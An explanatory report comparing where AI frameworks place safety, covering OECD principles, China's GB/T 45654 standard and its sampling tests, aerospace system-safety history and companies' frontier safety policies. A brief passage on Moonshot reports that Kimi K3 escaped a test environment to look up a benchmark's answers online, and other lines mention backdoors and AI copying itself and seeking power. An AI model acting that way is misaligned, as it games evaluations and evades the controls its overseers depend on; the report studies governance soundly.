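# Safety as a separate section or a requirement at every stage in AI frameworks

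## What makes a safety rule a real requirement

An AI framework is a document, or a set of documents, on how an organisation, industry or country should manage artificial intelligence. Frameworks include laws, technical standards, official guidance and companies' own policies. Almost all of them cover safety, but they put it in different places. In a separate structure, safety has its own section, document or team, apart from the rules for building the system. In a cross-cutting structure, safety duties apply at every stage, from the first design until the operator switches the system off. Missile and spacecraft engineers faced the same choice in the 1950s and 1960s, and their experience is still some of the better evidence on it.

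A safety rule's place in a framework matters little if the rule has no force. The OECD, an organisation of 38 countries, states in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019, last revised in 2024) that AI systems "should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". By contrast, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard for generative AI services, states that a provider shall keep the "qualified rate" of its model's output at 90 percent or more. An output qualifies if it shows none of 31 listed types of risk.

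An engineer can test a model against the Chinese clause by drawing a sample of outputs, counting the bad ones and checking whether the model meets the 90 percent threshold. The OECD principle gives an engineer nothing specific to do, and it is hard to say what failing it would look like. The Chinese clause isn't necessarily the better protection, since 90 percent may be the wrong number and the list may miss the risk that matters.

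### Which texts bind, and which words

A law binds everyone within its scope, and a court or regulator can punish a breach. Under the drafting rules of the two main international standards bodies, ISO/IEC (2021), a standard imposes no obligation by itself, but a law or contract can create one by referring to it. Even a very strict standard may therefore bind nobody until, for example, a line in a purchasing contract makes it compulsory for a supplier.

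Guidance is an authority's advice on how to meet its expectations, and it can give exact figures without being binding. *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020), guidance on home glucose meters from the FDA, the US medicines regulator, is labeled "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations". According to MDedge's *Performance Requirements for Glucometer Systems*, the FDA recommends that at least 95 percent of readings fall within 15 percent of the true value, and at least 99 percent within 20 percent. A manufacturer that wants the agency's approval still has an obvious reason to meet these figures. Company policies bind staff for as long as management enforces them, and the company can rewrite them.

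In a standard, the verb determines whether a rule is a requirement. Under the ISO/IEC rules, "shall" marks a requirement, an objectively verifiable criterion that a user has to meet without deviation to claim conformance. "Should" marks a recommendation, a course that the drafters think suitable without ruling out others. "May" gives permission. Drafters reserve "must" for constraints from outside the document, such as a national law or a law of nature, and their own example is that fish must maintain a balance of salt and water. "Must" therefore does not mark a requirement of the standard, although most readers would rank it above "shall". Statutes do not follow this convention, and both words are normally binding in them.

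Whether a safety rule is a requirement depends on its position in the standard as well as its wording. A user has to follow the normative text to claim compliance, while informative text only explains or suggests. Even in the normative text, a "should" is optional. In the Chinese clause, the 90 percent figure is in the main text with a "shall", but the list of 31 risks and the method for measuring the rate are in appendices marked "for reference", which makes them less binding than the figure itself.

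The ISO/IEC drafting rules also ban phrases such as "sufficiently strong", because two honest inspectors could disagree about them, and allow only requirements that someone can verify. This keeps out empty clauses. A drawback that gets less attention is that a hazard nobody knows how to test for cannot become a requirement, however serious it is. This leaves a gap for AI, since developers have good tests for some failures and poor ones for others.

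### Six questions to put to any rule

A working requirement differs from a statement of values mainly by specifying six things: what triggers the rule, what action must be taken, at which stage, what the pass mark is, who checks, and what happens after a failure.

| Question | OECD principle | Standardization Administration of China clause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any AI system | Offering a generative AI service to the public |
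| Act | None in particular | Keep the qualified rate at or above the mark |
| Stage | All of them | No stage stated; the test samples what the model generates |
| Pass mark | No "unreasonable" risk, with no measure of what is reasonable | 90 percent of sampled outputs free of 31 types of risk |
| Who checks | Nobody checks systems; an OECD committee reports every few years on how governments apply the text | Nobody stated; regulators and outside evaluators can use the standard as a reference |
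| After a failure | Nothing; the text is a political commitment, without legal force | Nothing in the clause; any penalty has to come from elsewhere |

The Chinese clause does much better on the act and the pass mark, but only slightly better on the last two rows. That is easy to miss because a numerical pass mark looks like enforcement.

Glucose meters show how much those two rows can matter. People with diabetes use the readings to decide how much insulin to inject, so a bad meter can lead to a bad dose. Under the international standard, ISO 15197, a meter passes if at least 95 percent of its results are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory reading when blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15 percent when it is higher. Manufacturers often use the standard to obtain the CE mark, which they need to sell in the European Union. In *System accuracy evaluation of 18 CE-marked current-generation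 blood glucose monitoring systems* (2020), Pleus, Baumstark and colleagues bought 18 such meters from pharmacies across Europe and tested each on blood from 100 people. Fourteen passed, and the worst of the other four got only 89 percent of its readings within the limits.

The team tested one batch of test strips per meter, while the standard calls for three, so a failing meter may have had an unlucky batch. That doesn't help a patient who buys that batch. The requirement was exact and the products carried a legal mark, but more than a fifth of them still fell short once on sale. Pleus and colleagues conclude that someone needs to test meters regularly after they go on sale. Their recommendation concerns who checks the meters and doesn't change the standard for passing.

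A device can meet a pass mark and still carry risk. *User Performance Evaluation of Four Blood Glucose Monitoring Systems* found that all four meters satisfied the ISO criteria when trained staff used them. Yet when the researchers modelled insulin doses from the readings, the errors ranged from about 2.5 units too little to 1.4 units too much. Whoever sets a pass mark is choosing a risk tolerance, the amount of remaining risk that an organisation or regulator will accept.

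### The stages of a system's life

To say at which stage a safety rule applies, a framework needs a list of stages. The OECD names seven: planning and design; collecting and processing data; building or adapting a model; testing; deployment; operation and monitoring; and retirement. It says these stages often repeat and need not come in order. Dash, Choudaha and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising AI Safety*, a report from the National Law University Delhi, use five because they found that the risks and remedies in some neighbouring stages were much the same.

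Eight stages are more useful for comparing frameworks: design, data selection, training, evaluation, deployment, operation, change and retirement. Change is added because accidents frequently happen after a safe design has become unsafe, as Nancy Leveson, an aerospace safety engineer at MIT, explains in the textbook chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering*. This happens when someone alters the system or its surroundings shift, and the assumptions behind the original safety analysis no longer hold. Developers update AI models often, so a rule that covers only the first release can quickly become outdated.

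### Four meanings of "separate"

"Separate" can describe a section of a longer document, a standalone document, a team with its own staff and head, or a single stage, usually a check just before release. Any of these can exist without the others, but an argument about one is easily mistaken for an argument about another.

The Standardization Administration of China's standard is a separate document devoted entirely to safety, but its requirements apply from the start of development, not only at a final inspection. Before collecting data from a source, a provider must sample it, and may not collect from it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or otherwise barred. The provider must sample the data again after collection. During training, it must treat the safety of the model's output as one of its main measures of quality. The 90 percent mark applies only after these steps.

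The OECD text gives safety its own heading, as one of five principles, and the language under that heading covers the entire lifecycle. Under the accountability principle, it also recommends that organisations manage risk in every phase. These provisions are all worded as "should" in a text that is not legally binding, so they impose no duty at any stage.

How a company organises its safety teams does not determine which tests a model has to pass, because the company can dissolve a team and keep its written policy, or keep the team and weaken the policy. In July 2026 OpenAI put safety and research together under a new vice-president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. A month later, a dispute arose over whether OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic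 risks from the company's models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

Standards drafters have long preferred to check safety as a separate step. The ISO/IEC rules favour requirements on performance over requirements on design, so a standard for tables should set a test of stability and strength rather than require four wooden legs. For the same reason, drafters usually omit rules about the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the finished product. They allow exceptions, such as pressure vessels, where inspectors have to watch the manufacture itself.

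A safety check at the end of development is enough if tests on the finished AI model can expose its dangerous faults, and developers can work as they please until then. But if some faults can get past every final test, someone has to oversee the training too.

### The case for giving safety an owner

The best-known argument for a separate safety function comes from the US Air Force's development of the Atlas and Titan missiles in the 1950s, which Leveson (2013) describes in *An Introduction to System Safety*. No one was specifically responsible for system safety. Each designer, manager and engineer answered for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and many problems where components connected went unnoticed. Within eighteen months of the 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four had blown up in their silos during testing. The Minuteman missile then became the first weapon whose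 contract required a formal safety programme. After the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967, NASA hired Jerome Lederer to head safety and set up a similar programme.

A separate safety team makes it clear who is responsible for hazards. When safety is everyone's job, a hazard between two people's jobs can belong to neither. A separate team can also build expertise. Analysts on Minuteman developed fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it, and a design engineer with a deadline is unlikely to invent or master such methods. Supporters of separate teams point to independence as well, since a manager who answers for the launch date is badly placed to judge whether a safety concern justifies a delay. And a safety team has its own budget line, so someone has to decide to cut it and others can object, whereas hours that forty engineers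 were meant to spend on safety can disappear without anyone deciding to cut them.

Atlas is only one case, and its engineers were also working with new and barely tested technology, so the lack of a safety owner does not fully explain what went wrong. A dedicated programme also does not last by itself. Leveson writes that many of NASA's effective practices were later replaced by reliability engineering, which focuses on preventing parts from failing and can miss accidents in which every part works.

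### The case for building safety in

Leveson is also the leading advocate of the other side. She estimates that engineers make 70 to 90 percent of safety-related design decisions during concept development, requirements and architecture, before there is anything to test. A team that designs first and looks for hazards afterwards usually has to add protective equipment, which costs more and works less well than removing the hazard would have. The 2026 paper *Beyond Normal Accidents* repeats the point more strongly, ranking protection systems and redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. It cites Leveson's earlier book *Safeware* for this, so it adds no independent evidence.

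*Integrating Safety into System Engineering* criticizes keeping safety information in separate documents. A hazard log is necessary but not sufficient, because designers are unlikely to read through volumes of analysis to find the parts that concern their own component. Leveson proposes putting the safety information, and the reasons for each decision, into the specification that designers already use.

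In *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety*, Tewari and Hickok (2026) summarise two sessions at a February 2026 meeting where participants argued that safety has to be built into a system's foundations, from model design and data sourcing to monitoring, and cannot be a layer developers add after deployment. One participant described India's approach as an attempt to treat trustworthiness as a property of the design. Dash and colleagues base their whole report on the same premise.

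It is uncertain how far the engineering evidence applies to AI. Leveson's article gives no source for the 70 to 90 percent range, which counts decisions rather than accidents and comes from a field that builds hardware. Developers can also retrain a chat model or add a filter late in development, which is much easier than redesigning a missile. Early analysis is hard even in aerospace. Fleming and Leveson (2018), in *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development*, name weak analytical tools at the concept stage as the main barrier to designing safety in from the start. A rule that requires a hazard analysis before training is therefore limited by how well anyone can do that analysis so early.

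The two arguments conflict less than their supporters suggest. The argument for ownership is mostly about teams, and the argument for building safety in is mostly about timing and where the information is recorded. Leveson holds both positions. In her approach, a specialist group does the hazard analysis, starting at the concept stage, and puts the results in the designers' own documents. The main conflict is over money and authority, and it arises when a company says that safety is now everyone's responsibility and closes the group whose job it was.

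### A wrong dose

A hypothetical case makes the frameworks easier to compare. A company trains a general chat model on text from the web. A second firm buys access to the model and uses it to build a public app that answers questions about medicine doses. The hazard is that a parent asks how much paracetamol a two-year-old can have and the app gives the adult dose. This use is realistic, since speakers at the meeting Tewari and Hickok describe were already worried about patients taking health questions to chat tools.

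The error can enter at almost any stage. At the design stage, the app firm decides whether to state doses or send people to the leaflet in the box. The developer's web data may include outdated doses, or pages that confuse milligrams with micrograms. Training may reward a confident answer over a question about the child's weight. The developer's evaluation may contain no dosing questions, because the model is for general use, and the app firm may deploy it assuming that someone earlier in the process asked them. In operation, a parent who received a bad answer may have nowhere to report it. When the developer updates the model, the firm's earlier test results apply to a version no longer in use. Retirement also carries some risk if old copies of the app stay on people's phones after the firm has stopped correcting it.

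This can happen even if neither company is careless. Leveson gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that was lost even though each component worked as specified. The problem was the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines. Similarly, the model could pass every test for a general assistant and the app could pass every test for a working app, while each company assumed the other was responsible for taking the patient's age into account.

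A pass mark for such an app would also need to account for how serious each error is. A plain accuracy score counts an answer 5 percent too high and an answer ten times too high as one mistake each. For glucose meters, ISO 15197 has a second criterion that requires at least 99 percent of results to fall in the clinically acceptable zones of an error chart, so a dangerous misreading counts more than a harmless one.

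## A separate safety section in China's national AI standards

China's national plan for AI standards gives safety its own section. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued the plan, *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), with the internet regulator, the state planning commission and the national standards body. It gives the committees that write standards a list of subjects and a target of more than 50 new national and industry standards by 2026. It places no duty on companies that train models. By August 2026 China had nearly 200 key AI standards, according to a vice-minister cited in People's Daily Online's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

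### Part G and the other six parts

The guidelines have seven parts: shared basics such as terminology (A); data, chips and computing centres (B); key technologies (C); products and services (D); the use of AI in manufacturing (E); industries such as finance and healthcare (F); and safety and governance (G). The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, so Part G covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

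Part G covers safety "throughout the lifecycle" of AI technology, products, systems, applications and services. Its headings include network security, safety management, safety testing, labels on AI-generated content, and the safety of data, algorithms, models and products. Its second half, on governance, adds robustness, traceability, fairness, explainability and ethics review.

The entries in Part C, where a committee would look before it wrote a standard for a particular technology, give a different picture.

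| Entry in Part C | What it lists | Safety items |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Technical requirements for training, inference and deployment; evaluation methods; maturity of services; evaluation of generated content | None by name, though evaluating content could include it |
| Intelligent agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) | Reinforcement learning, splitting up tasks, prompt engineering, data interfaces, human-computer collaboration, autonomous operation, agreement among several agents | None by name |
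| Embodied AI (AI with a physical body, such as a robot) | Interaction, learning of behaviour, simulation, reasoning, navigation, groups of robots | None |

The agents entry is the most surprising because it covers "autonomous operation" but includes neither a limit on what an agent may do without permission nor a way to stop it. Part G doesn't mention agents or robots. The plan allows a committee to write a safety standard for agents under Part G's heading for products and applications, but someone has to notice the need. The committee that writes the technical standard for agents can finish its work without considering safety.

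The previous edition, the Chinese central government's *National New Generation AI Standards System Construction Guide* (2020), has eight parts, the last of which, on security and ethics, "runs through the other parts". Its product entry for service robots also includes safe use, and its entry for smart vehicles includes network security. The 2024 entries for robots and vehicles cover perception, decision-making and control, but omit both items.

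It is easy to read too much into this change. Safety was also a separate part in 2020, and neither edition requires committees to put a safety clause in every standard. The 2020 phrase applied safety across the plan's other subjects, while the 2024 phrase applies it across the stages of a system's life, and a plan can cover every stage but still miss a technology. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards work, describes the 2024 text as an overhaul of the older one, so the drafters may have dropped the phrase without meaning much by it.

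The 2024 edition appears to be current as of December 2026. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who put the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology text into English, had seen no newer edition by October 2025.

### From the plan to a working rule

Engineers encounter Part G through individual standards. The most important one for chat models is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which contains the 90 percent clause used as an example above. It took effect on November 1, 2025, and Technical Committee 260 (TC260), China's committee for cybersecurity standards, manages it. The organisations that drafted it include a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and companies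 whose services it covers, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

TC260 based the standard on a technical document it had published in February 2024, four months before the date on the national guidelines. In January 2025 it asked for comments on a draft system of AI safety standards, sorted by the risk they address. The draft covers three kinds of risk inside AI systems (in models, data and the surrounding system) and four that arise in use (network, physical, cognitive and ethical). The ministry's plan is instead organised by technology, with safety in a separate section at the end. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), the committee had by then published 12 recommended national standards on AI safety and was working on one mandatory standard.

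GB/T 45654 is a separate safety document, but its duties cover seven of the eight stages used here for comparing frameworks.

| Stage | Main duty in the standard | Pass mark in the main text | Test in Appendix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Show that generative AI is necessary, suitable and safe in each field of use | None | Read the scope documents |
| Data selection | Sample every source before and after collection | Reject the source if over 5 percent of content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Read at least 10 percent of the sampling records |
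| Data selection | Filter all training data | None | 4,000 items by hand at 96 percent clean; 10 percent of the data by machine at 98 percent |
| Training | Treat the safety of output as one of the primary measures of quality; look for backdoors | None | Read the technical plans and training records |
| Evaluation | Keep output free of the 31 listed risks | 90 percent | At least 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by machine, from a bank of at least 2,000 |
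| Deployment | Publish the service's limits and intended users | None | Check documents and what users see |
| Operation | Monitor inputs, employ monitoring staff, accept complaints | None | Read logs and records |
| Change | Have a procedure for a new safety assessment after important updates | None | Check that a record exists for each important update |
| Retirement | No duty | None | None |

The duties are most detailed at the data stage. A provider that collects its own data must keep records of where it came from. A provider that buys data must not use it unless the seller has made commitments about its source, quality and safety. Providers also need more than one source for each language and each type of data. For training data, "unhealthy" covers 29 of the 31 risks. It is the translators' word for content that Chinese rules treat as harmful but that isn't necessarily illegal.

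The standard then regulates the people who label data. Providers must train and test annotators, and only those who pass may do the work. The person who labels an item may not review it. A reviewer must approve every item labelled to teach the model to answer safely. These rules govern how the model is made, which a final test can't do. However, safety labelling only "should" cover all 31 risks, and full coverage is optional under Appendix B. Two companion standards cover these stages in more detail, GB/T 45674 on data annotation and GB/T 45652 on data for pre-training and fine-tuning.

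During training, the provider must regularly check for backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input can trigger) and audit the open-source software it builds with. It may also use a bank of dangerous questions to improve the model and retest it after each change, but the standard gives this as an example and does not require it.

The standard requires providers to have a procedure for "important" updates but doesn't define "important", so each provider decides when the procedure applies. A company that releases small changes every week could go a long time without making one it considers important.

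### What the sampling can and cannot catch

Most of the numerical thresholds for these duties are in Appendix B, which is informative, not binding. The main text requires a provider to filter all its training data but doesn't state how clean the result has to be. The 96 and 98 percent thresholds appear only in the appendix, so a provider could miss both and still claim to have followed the standard. A reviewer with no other measure will probably use the one in the appendix.

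The hand check works as follows. For each type of data, such as text or images, someone draws at least 4,000 items at random and reads them, and at least 96 percent have to be clean. That leaves room for 160 bad items. The margin of error comes from the usual formula for a proportion:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.96 and n = 4,000, the result is 0.006, or 0.6 percentage points. A dataset that scores exactly 96 percent is very likely between 95.4 and 96.6 percent clean, whether it contains ten million items or ten billion. A sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the overall share of bad content well. A dataset that was actually 95 percent clean would pass about one time in 500.

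Rare faults are another matter. Suppose that one item in 100,000 contains a particular dangerous error. The chance that at least one such item turns up in the sample is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^4,000 ≈ 0.039

or about 4 percent. In a dataset of a billion documents there would be 10,000 copies of the error, and 24 times out of 25 the reader would see none of them. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one, somebody would have to read about 300,000 items. Even a lucky draw changes little, because the reader would record one bad item out of the 160 allowed, and the dataset would pass.

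The machine check examines far more documents. Ten percent of a billion documents is 100 million, which would include about 1,000 copies of the error. But keywords and classification models find only what someone has prepared them to find, and the 98 percent mark allows two million bad documents in that sample. Both checks measure the overall quality of the data rather than search for a specific hazard. Appendix B also calls for checking at least 4,000 items from the whole training set for personal information, but that wouldn't find a dangerous error either.

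The 5 percent rule for data sources has a more basic problem, since neither the main text nor the appendix sets a sample size for it. If a provider checked 20 pages from a website where 10 percent of the content is bad, it would find at most one bad page, and so accept the site, about 39 percent of the time. With 1,000 pages, it would almost never accept the site.

The output test has a different weakness, because a model can fail every question on several risks and still pass. The bank of questions must include at least 50 for each of the 17 risks concerning political and social values or discrimination, and at least 20 for each of the other 14. That makes 1,130 questions, and the provider chooses the rest. Seven of the 14 are violations of other people's rights, including endangering someone's physical or mental health. If a bank of 2,000 questions had only the minimum 20 for each of these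 seven, a model could fail all 140 and lose only 7 percentage points. It would still score above the required 90 percent if it did well on the other questions. A separate minimum score for each risk would prevent this, but the standard doesn't set one.

Appendix B includes a second test to guard against gaming the score by having the model refuse every awkward question. It uses at least 300 questions that the model should refuse and 300 that it shouldn't. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second, which includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes.

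### How a recommended standard gains force

GB/T 45654 is a recommended standard, as the T indicates, so its force comes from regulations called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), these require a provider to file with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", meaning roughly that it can shape what people think or move them to act together. The standard's introduction lists filing and registration among the tasks it supports. The standard gives officials something to measure when they decide whether a service is safe enough.

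A provider files its algorithm with the central office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and its generative AI service with the regulator's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). An app that only calls a model that has already been filed follows a simpler process, registering with a local office.

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 apps or functions had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports a total of 748 filed services at the end of 2025. So 497 services completed filing in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing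 or registration number.

These figures show that filing is a routine part of launching an AI service in China, and most AI standards lack comparable evidence of use. They don't show how strict the process is, because the regulator's notice doesn't include the number of filings that officials refused or sent back. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the 90 percent mark stops weak models or whether every applicant eventually gets through. The authorities completed 133 filings in September and October 2026, about two a day. Provincial offices can manage that load, but it doesn't suggest that each filing involved months of testing.

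Filing also affects what the earlier duties amount to in practice, because a company only has to complete it before offering a finished model to the public. The standard covers services to the public, so a company can train a model and use it internally without filing. An official who wants to know whether the company rejected bad data sources has to check afterward, and most of the checks that Appendix B provides for data and training consist of reading the company's own records. The duty applies at the data stage, but the inspection comes at the end, when a missing record is much easier to fix than a badly trained model. How far this encourages paper compliance is a question for later.

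CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce the stricter measures at all. In their introduction to the text from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, they cite "cutthroat competition" and the speed at which Chinese companies replace their models, but give no examples of companies that broke the rules. Their doubt is plausible for the data rules, where an outsider would have to take the records largely on trust, but less so for the output test, which an official could repeat in a few days.

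### What the 31 risks leave out

The 31 risks listed in the standard limit how broad its rules can be. They fall into five groups: eight violations of what the standard calls socialist core values, including subversion of the state, separatism, terrorism and pornography; nine kinds of discrimination; five commercial violations; seven violations of other people's rights; and two on inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The tests focus most on the first two groups. The question bank has larger minimums for them, and Appendix B calls for a library of at least 10,000 banned or suspicious keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. It sets no keyword minimum for risks in the other three groups.

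The list does not mention help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or AI systems that escape their operators' control. Some of these risks could arguably fit under "endangering national security" or the catch-all for content that the law prohibits. But an engineer who has to write 50 questions for each heading will probably write about politics under a political heading such as national security.

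China's official texts discuss severe risks at length, but the main standard behind filing has no test aimed at them. In September 2025, five months after that standard came out, TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a move from a fixed list of risks to governance across the whole life cycle. The framework covers models that could give terrorists the knowledge to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. It also raises the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's abilities, after which systems might copy themselves and seek power. In May 2026 the committee released guidelines on ethics and safety in AI applications, which the World Internet Conference (2026) calls a "principle-based and reference technical document".

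The gap matters more if companies test only for what the rules list, and there is some evidence that they do. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe what they heard at an AI conference in Shanghai that July. Graylin writes that leading Chinese labs generally treat safety as a "compliance obligation" rather than a research priority of their own. People close to the regulators described safety as a matter of security and control of information. Misuse of AI for weapons got comparatively little attention, and loss of control was largely absent from the labs' priorities.

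This testimony comes from unnamed people at a trade event, some of whom were advocating a position. Several argued that American limits on chip exports leave Chinese labs with too little computing power for safety tests, a claim that serves those labs' interests. The same report also contains evidence to the contrary. Triolo describes a growing network of specialised Chinese institutions for safety evaluation, and Graylin notes that loss of control is gaining attention in some of them. Safety research seems to be spreading faster in institutes than in the companies that build the models. If so, the list of 31 risks has a great deal of influence, because companies with no safety agenda of their own will use it to decide what to look for.

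### Did a rule make Moonshot remove hacking data?

A decision by Moonshot, a Beijing company, doesn't fit that picture. In October 2026 it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from training before the open release. This was a safety measure against a severe risk, taken at the data and training stages, and it raises the question of whether any rule required it.

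Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the cuts. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5 percent of tasks, the released model 81 percent, and the previous model, Kimi K3, 33.3 percent. The cuts therefore reduced the model's hacking ability by about a tenth, while the rest of the upgrade more than doubled it. This is probably largely because Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, and finding a flaw to attack a program is similar to finding one to fix it.

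GB/T 45654 is an unlikely source for the decision. Providers must screen training data for 29 risks, and cyberattack material is not among them unless it falls under the catch-all for prohibited content. If it does, the same duty would already have applied to Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, months after the standard took effect. The standard also defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface for users or programmers. Moonshot does that in its apps, but publishing a file for others to download doesn't obviously count.

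A proposed export rule comes closer. On October 16, a week before the release, two ministries published a draft that would ban or restrict the export of 40 technologies, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that it would prohibit exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools that find vulnerabilities. Publishing weights that anyone in the world can download might well count as an export, but the draft was still open for comment when Moonshot made its announcement. In the meantime, exporters of certain listed technologies had to register in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). This duty to notify didn't require them to remove anything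 from a model. The draft also came too late, since a company can't choose its training data, train a model of nearly three trillion parameters and test it against an uncut version in seven days.

No rule in force appears to have required the removal. Moonshot's stated reason was that it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Outside pressure may have contributed to the decision. According to Forkast, British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from carrying out offensive cyber operations. In August, the model drew more scrutiny after it escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The company may also have expected export controls, as the press had reported since July that the government was considering limits on advanced models.

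Moonshot's measure does well on two of the six questions, the act and the stage, and badly on the other four. The company chose the trigger and ran the test itself. Its aim of not extending the frontier could serve as a pass mark, but only Moonshot decides where the frontier is. It faces no consequence if it goes back to the full data for its next model. American labs usually make such decisions under a published policy for severe risks, so outsiders can at least hold them to its text.

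### The wrong dose under the Chinese standard

The medicine app that gives a parent the adult dose for a two-year-old shows how the standard deals with an ordinary hazard unrelated to politics or weapons.

The standard offers little protection against inaccurate or unreliable content at the data stage. Providers screen sources for 29 of the 31 risks, and those are the two left out. A web page that confuses milligrams with micrograms gets through unless a reviewer who knows the right dose classes it as "false and harmful information" or as a danger to someone's health. Sampling would rarely bring up the page anyway. The developer is more likely to catch the error in data that it commissions. If it pays annotators to write sample answers about medicines, it has to check part of every batch by hand, and the annotators must redo the batch if it finds one inaccurate answer.

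The developer must use "technical measures" to make the finished model's answers more accurate, but doesn't have to reach a set level of accuracy. The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that try to provoke illegal content, but "all other questions shall be answered". The bank of questions that a model shouldn't refuse also covers health. A developer could therefore breach the standard by making its general model refuse every question about doses, even though that is arguably the safest course for a product not designed for medicine. Asking for the child's weight before giving a dose would presumably still count as answering.

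The output test includes at least 20 questions on danger to health and 40 on inaccurate or unreliable content, but none of them has to concern medicines, let alone children. The standard does specifically require medical information services to have protections "appropriate to the level of risk". A dose calculator that requires age and weight would satisfy this. A line of small print telling parents to consult a doctor might too, and Appendix B gives an inspector no way to decide between them. The ISO/IEC drafting rules are meant to keep this sort of wording out of standards.

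The standard is more useful once the app is running. The app firm has to tell users about the limits of the service and give them a way to complain, and it must deal with complaints within a time limit, so the parent who received the adult dose could report it. If the app is registered, it also displays the name and number of the model behind it, so the complaint can be traced to the developer. When the developer updates the model, its procedure requires a new assessment if it considers the update important. The standard doesn't require the developer to warn the app firm, which ran its own tests on the old version.

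The app may not have to register. Under the Interim Measures, filing and registration depend on a service's power to shape public opinion or mobilise people, and an app that tells parents how much medicine to give has little power to do either.

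## Separate safety frameworks at AI companies

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. It is a separate document, and other policies cover ordinary harms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework that September. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares the frameworks of the twelve companies that had one by December 2025. The companies wrote them voluntarily, although California law now requires large developers to have one.

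### From a named risk to a decision

Most of these policies follow the same five steps. The company names a severe risk and works out how a model could cause it. It sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. It evaluates the model against the threshold, applies the safeguards if the model has reached it, and decides whether to continue.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process of making one without human help. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions will look weaker than it is, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never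 refuses and gives it the best available tools. OpenAI still treats the result as the minimum an attacker could get from the model.

Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who has them can remove the other safeguards. Others limit what users can do with the product, for example by training the model to refuse certain requests or by screening conversations. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group then judges whether the safeguards are good enough. The chief executive, or someone they name, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk.

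This last step is a gate, a point at which work may not continue until a stated condition is met, and companies put it at different stages. Amazon promises only that it won't deploy a model whose risks it can't reduce. Meta won't release a model at its "high" risk level, and stops developing one at its "critical" level if it can't bring the risk down. Google DeepMind covers both development and deployment, but it gives only examples of its conditions, such as that the model's security matches or exceeds that of other models with similar abilities.

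### What the twelve policies share

METR counted how many of the policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of evaluations | 9 |
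| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests meant to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Every company explains how it may change its policy, but only eight give conditions for halting development, and METR's count of eight is generous. Its evidence for the chipmaker NVIDIA is one sentence about having "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", with no explanation of when a pause would be necessary. Anthropic is included because of a version of its policy that it replaced two months later.

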